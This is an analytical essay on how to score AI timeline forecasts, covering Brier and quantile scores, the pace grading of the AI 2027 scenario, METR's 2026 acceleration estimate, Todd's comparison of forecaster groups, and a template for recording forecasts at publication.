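The Brier score for a single yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

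| Stated probability | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 28% and reports it has an expected score of 0.20. Reporting 0% to look decisive would raise that to 0.28. But the Brier score barely separates small probabilities. If an event happens after one person gave it 4% and another gave it 1%, they score 0.92 and 0.98, although the first person gave it four times the probability.

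Scoring a forecast stated as percentiles requires the *quantile score*, also called the pinball score. For each percentile, the penalty is the gap between the stated date and the actual date, multiplied by a weight that depends on which came first. For a 90th percentile, the weight is 0.9 if the event comes later than the stated date and 0.1 if it comes earlier. For a 10th percentile the two weights swap, and for a median both are 0.5.

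The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave three percentile dates for each author's forecast of when the automated coder would arrive. The last two columns show the forecasts' scores, in years, for two invented arrival dates.

| | 10th | Median | 90th | Arrives July 2028 | Arrives January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 0.66 | 8.66 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 2.55 | 5.30 |
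| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 5.08 | 6.83 |

For July 2028, Kokotajlo's score is 0.1 × 1.5 years for the 10th percentile, plus 0.5 × 0.67 for the median, plus 0.1 × 1.75 for the 90th. Lifland's score is 5.08, almost eight times as high, and 4.2 of that comes from a 90th percentile in 2070. That penalty seems harsh, since hardly anyone's plans depend on whether the date is 2050 or 2070. Scoring the logarithm of the waiting time instead leaves the order unchanged but cuts Lifland's score to about one and a half times Kokotajlo's. Both versions reward honest forecasts, so the choice depends on which errors matter, and forecasters should choose before they know the outcome.

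Forecasters have a good reason to publish probabilities by fixed dates alongside percentiles, because each probability can be scored on its date. Nobody can calculate a quantile score until the event happens, and even then a 90th percentile of ">2050" is too imprecise to score exactly.

### Fifteen predictions are not fifteen tests

Predictions in a scenario that share a cause tend to come true or fail together, so checking dozens of them gives less evidence than running dozens of independent experiments.

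If n predictions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average error is roughly as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent predictions. For example, seven predictions about computing power with a correlation of 0.6 are about as informative as one and a half independent predictions.

A scenario also has to be judged by the percentile its author assigned to it. An author who sets a scenario near their 20th percentile date thinks there is about an 80% chance that events will happen later than it describes. One *AI 2027* author, who had placed that scenario near the 20th percentile, joined the discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical essay that lists things AI would still be unable to do by the end of 2027. The author agreed with most of the list as a median view. If the predictions they agreed on come true, they will barely distinguish that author's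 forecast from the essay's.

The April 2025 medians allow a rough estimate of how far events were expected to lag behind the story. *AI 2027* has the superhuman coder arriving 24 months after publication. Lifland's median was 2030, about 63 months after publication, which corresponds to 38% of the story's pace. Jurkovic's median corresponds to about 60%, and Kokotajlo's nearly even odds by the end of 2027 correspond to a little over 70%. These figures assume a constant pace, which none of the three expected, but they show that anything from 38% to 70% would have been unremarkable to at least one of them.

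### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated a *pace multiplier* for each of the story's quantitative predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. If the story reaches some level after six months and the real world takes nine, the multiplier is 0.67.

Overall, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. Taking the mean or median within each category of predictions and then combining the categories gave 58–66%, depending on the version. Combining the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

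A footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that the gap arises because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. For example, if seven compute predictions were exactly on pace and three other categories had one prediction each, at 50% of the predicted pace, the average over predictions would be 85% and the average over categories would be about 63%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because they are mostly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it companies will buy. That's a good reason, and they chose the less flattering figure. But someone who picks the method after seeing the data can change the result a lot, in this case from 58% to 84%.

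The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted for the scenario's leading company.

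METR's time horizon shows why a forecaster has to specify the prediction in advance. It rose at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the coder arrives on the story's date, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error. The same measurements are on schedule against the first curve and about a third too slow against the second. It is fairer to grade the graph with the error, because that is the one most people had seen.

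The worst problem was *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the start. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said that an important METR study had not come out when the story was written. A low pace here combines error in the forecast with error in the estimated starting value, and graders can't separate the two unless the forecasters recorded that value and how confident they were in it.

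The authors judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. They thought the race was closer than in the story, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine. They admitted that one passage, about how companies train their models to follow a written specification, was already true at publication. Predictions like that should not count in a forecast's favor, because every forecaster would have got them right.

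If events continued at 65% of the story's pace, its year of takeoff would begin in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates were earlier than either man's median for full coding automation at the time. So although the grading showed events moving more slowly than the story, it also suggested that the two men's medians had become too late.

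### The grade went up

A note added in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%. More data had come in, but the authors had also changed what they were grading. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions as out of date, left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into public and internal versions. The dropped benchmark predictions included the SWE-bench miss, so removing them could have raised the figure. Removing some compute predictions could have lowered it, since many of those had done well. Readers can't tell from the two totals how much of the rise came from faster progress, which the authors could have shown by also regrading the old list.

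The difference matters because Kokotajlo uses the grade as evidence. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied one in early 2028.

The biggest miss in August was the public salience of AI, which the authors had measured with a survey. The survey showed no change from a year earlier, but AI seemed much more prominent to the authors, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. A reader objected that their impression came from people who get excited about AI. One of the authors agreed that, other things being equal, outsiders should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions. Another suggestion was to drop salience, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. That makes sense for a grade of AI progress, but a grade of the whole story should include salience, and the authors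 could publish the two grades separately.

### Graders who didn't write the story

People who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, but wanting to have been right can bias their grades. Here the authors graded themselves harshly on uplift and perhaps a little leniently on salience.

The outside checks are less extensive. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put progress about one month behind the AI 2027 scenario. Six months after the scenario's publication, that is roughly 83% of the predicted pace, a higher figure than its authors gave a few months later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different set of forecasts, from a survey whose respondents mostly expected human-level AI by 2040. It found the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research mostly accurate.

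That survey shows which misses were peculiar to *AI 2027* and which were widely shared, probably because the question was hard. Its respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's revenue.

Two other records are worth copying in part. State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the next year by published rules. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This 48% hit rate is hard to judge because the forecasts lack probabilities, and the same rate could be excellent for predictions of unlikely events but poor for predictions of likely ones. *Situational Awareness A Two-Year Scorecard* grades the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and states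 in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the standard later.

### The surprise of November 2026

The sharpest test so far was of AI Futures Project's model rather than its *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reported that the pace had doubled, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the team's. The result also put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after it had lagged behind the scenario in every earlier grading.

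If METR's figure is exactly right, this is evidence against the model, since a rival distribution that gave such a speed-up a 15% chance would be favoured by at least 3.75 to 1. But the figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate behind it was 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The figure also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra pace turns 1.9 into 1.72, and 1.4 into 1.32. If Tadepalli is right that more computing power for experiments explains much of the gain, and AI's share is 40%, 1.9 becomes 1.36.

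An invented example shows how much such doubts weaken the test. Suppose a study like METR's reports a speed-up of at least 1.7 in 60% of cases when the true figure is 1.7 or more, and in 10% of cases when it is lower. Under a model that gives the large speed-up a 4% chance, the probability of such a report is 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 10% = 12%. Under the rival model, it is 17.5%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3.75 to about 1.5. If that 10% were 2%, the ratio would be about 2.5.

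Outsiders cannot easily judge how often a study like this gives a false alarm, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and had not seen the full version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

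One way to check a forecast is to work out what else would have to be true if it were right. Cotra reasons that progress depends on training compute as well as research insights, so doubling overall progress requires insights to come two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in insights, or four to nine times. As the easy ideas run out, labour has to speed up even more, perhaps tenfold. That is encouragingly close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff polls, though Tadepalli distrusts those polls.

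Other informed people were surprised too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document published six weeks earlier. That document came out after the August forecast, so the group could not have used it.

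A single surprise like this, on the high side, fits equally well with a distribution that was too narrow and with one that was wide enough but centred too low. Only a longer record can show which explanation is right, because a distribution that is too narrow will miss on both sides. The medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which hints that narrowness was at least part of the problem.

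A forecaster can be too sure about the next three months while being very unsure about a date decades away. Short-range forecasts can therefore be too narrow even though Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder spans more than 43 years. Authors should check the short-range forecasts separately, which they can do soon.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 matched, so the filtered forecast depends on the unusual combinations of inputs that produced those runs. They also looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Until they do, the filtered runs deserve less weight than the model did before the mismatch with METR's estimate.

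### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would take 6 months took 6 to 18.

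He included his own forecasts, most of them made for the LEAP panel from August 2025.

| | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
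| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of Todd's five panel forecasts were inside his intervals or seemed on track to be. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence about his calibration. The two misses were very large, though. They were also closer to one mistake than to two, because the questions were not independent. Todd explains that he had placed many forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

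Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

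The evidence for the ranking of groups is weaker than the evidence for the individual results. Todd chose the questions, and most concern benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Panel members gave numbers on set questions, but an executive's public remark has to be interpreted before it can be scored as a forecast. People who always expect fast progress will also score best in a period of fast progress, even if they have no skill, so the record would need to include a slow period before anyone could credit the company leaders with skill.

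Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors, so his assessment is only partly independent. Todd himself checked revenue. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario was therefore much too cautious about revenue, although it is often criticised as too aggressive.

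### What to record at publication

A reader needs to know who made a forecast, when, how, about what and on what condition. Scoring the forecast later requires more information. Here is an invented record for one milestone.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2029, 10% never |
| Percentile dates | 10th: March 2027; median: January 2029; 90th: none |
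| Starting value | AI makes coders 2 times as fast in August 2026; 80% interval 1.2 to 3 |
| Evidence | A named outside survey of engineers, or the closest published substitute if it stops |
| Judge | Two named people outside the group; a third decides if they disagree |
| Void if | Deliberate measures delay the milestone by more than a month |
| Score | Brier for each fixed date, calculated the following January |
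| Rival forecast | A straight continuation of the past two years' trend |

A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a rival forecast. For example, a Brier score of 0.2 is poor if a simple extrapolation of the trend would have scored 0.1.

For a scenario, the record also needs a list of the predictions to be graded, sorted into weighted groups. Authors should mark the predictions that are already true and include several on which they and their critics disagree, with both sides' probabilities for each. They can add predictions later, but they should still grade every prediction on the original list or explain why they can no longer measure it. They should store the original list, the code and the exact curve behind any chart in a dated copy that they can't edit.
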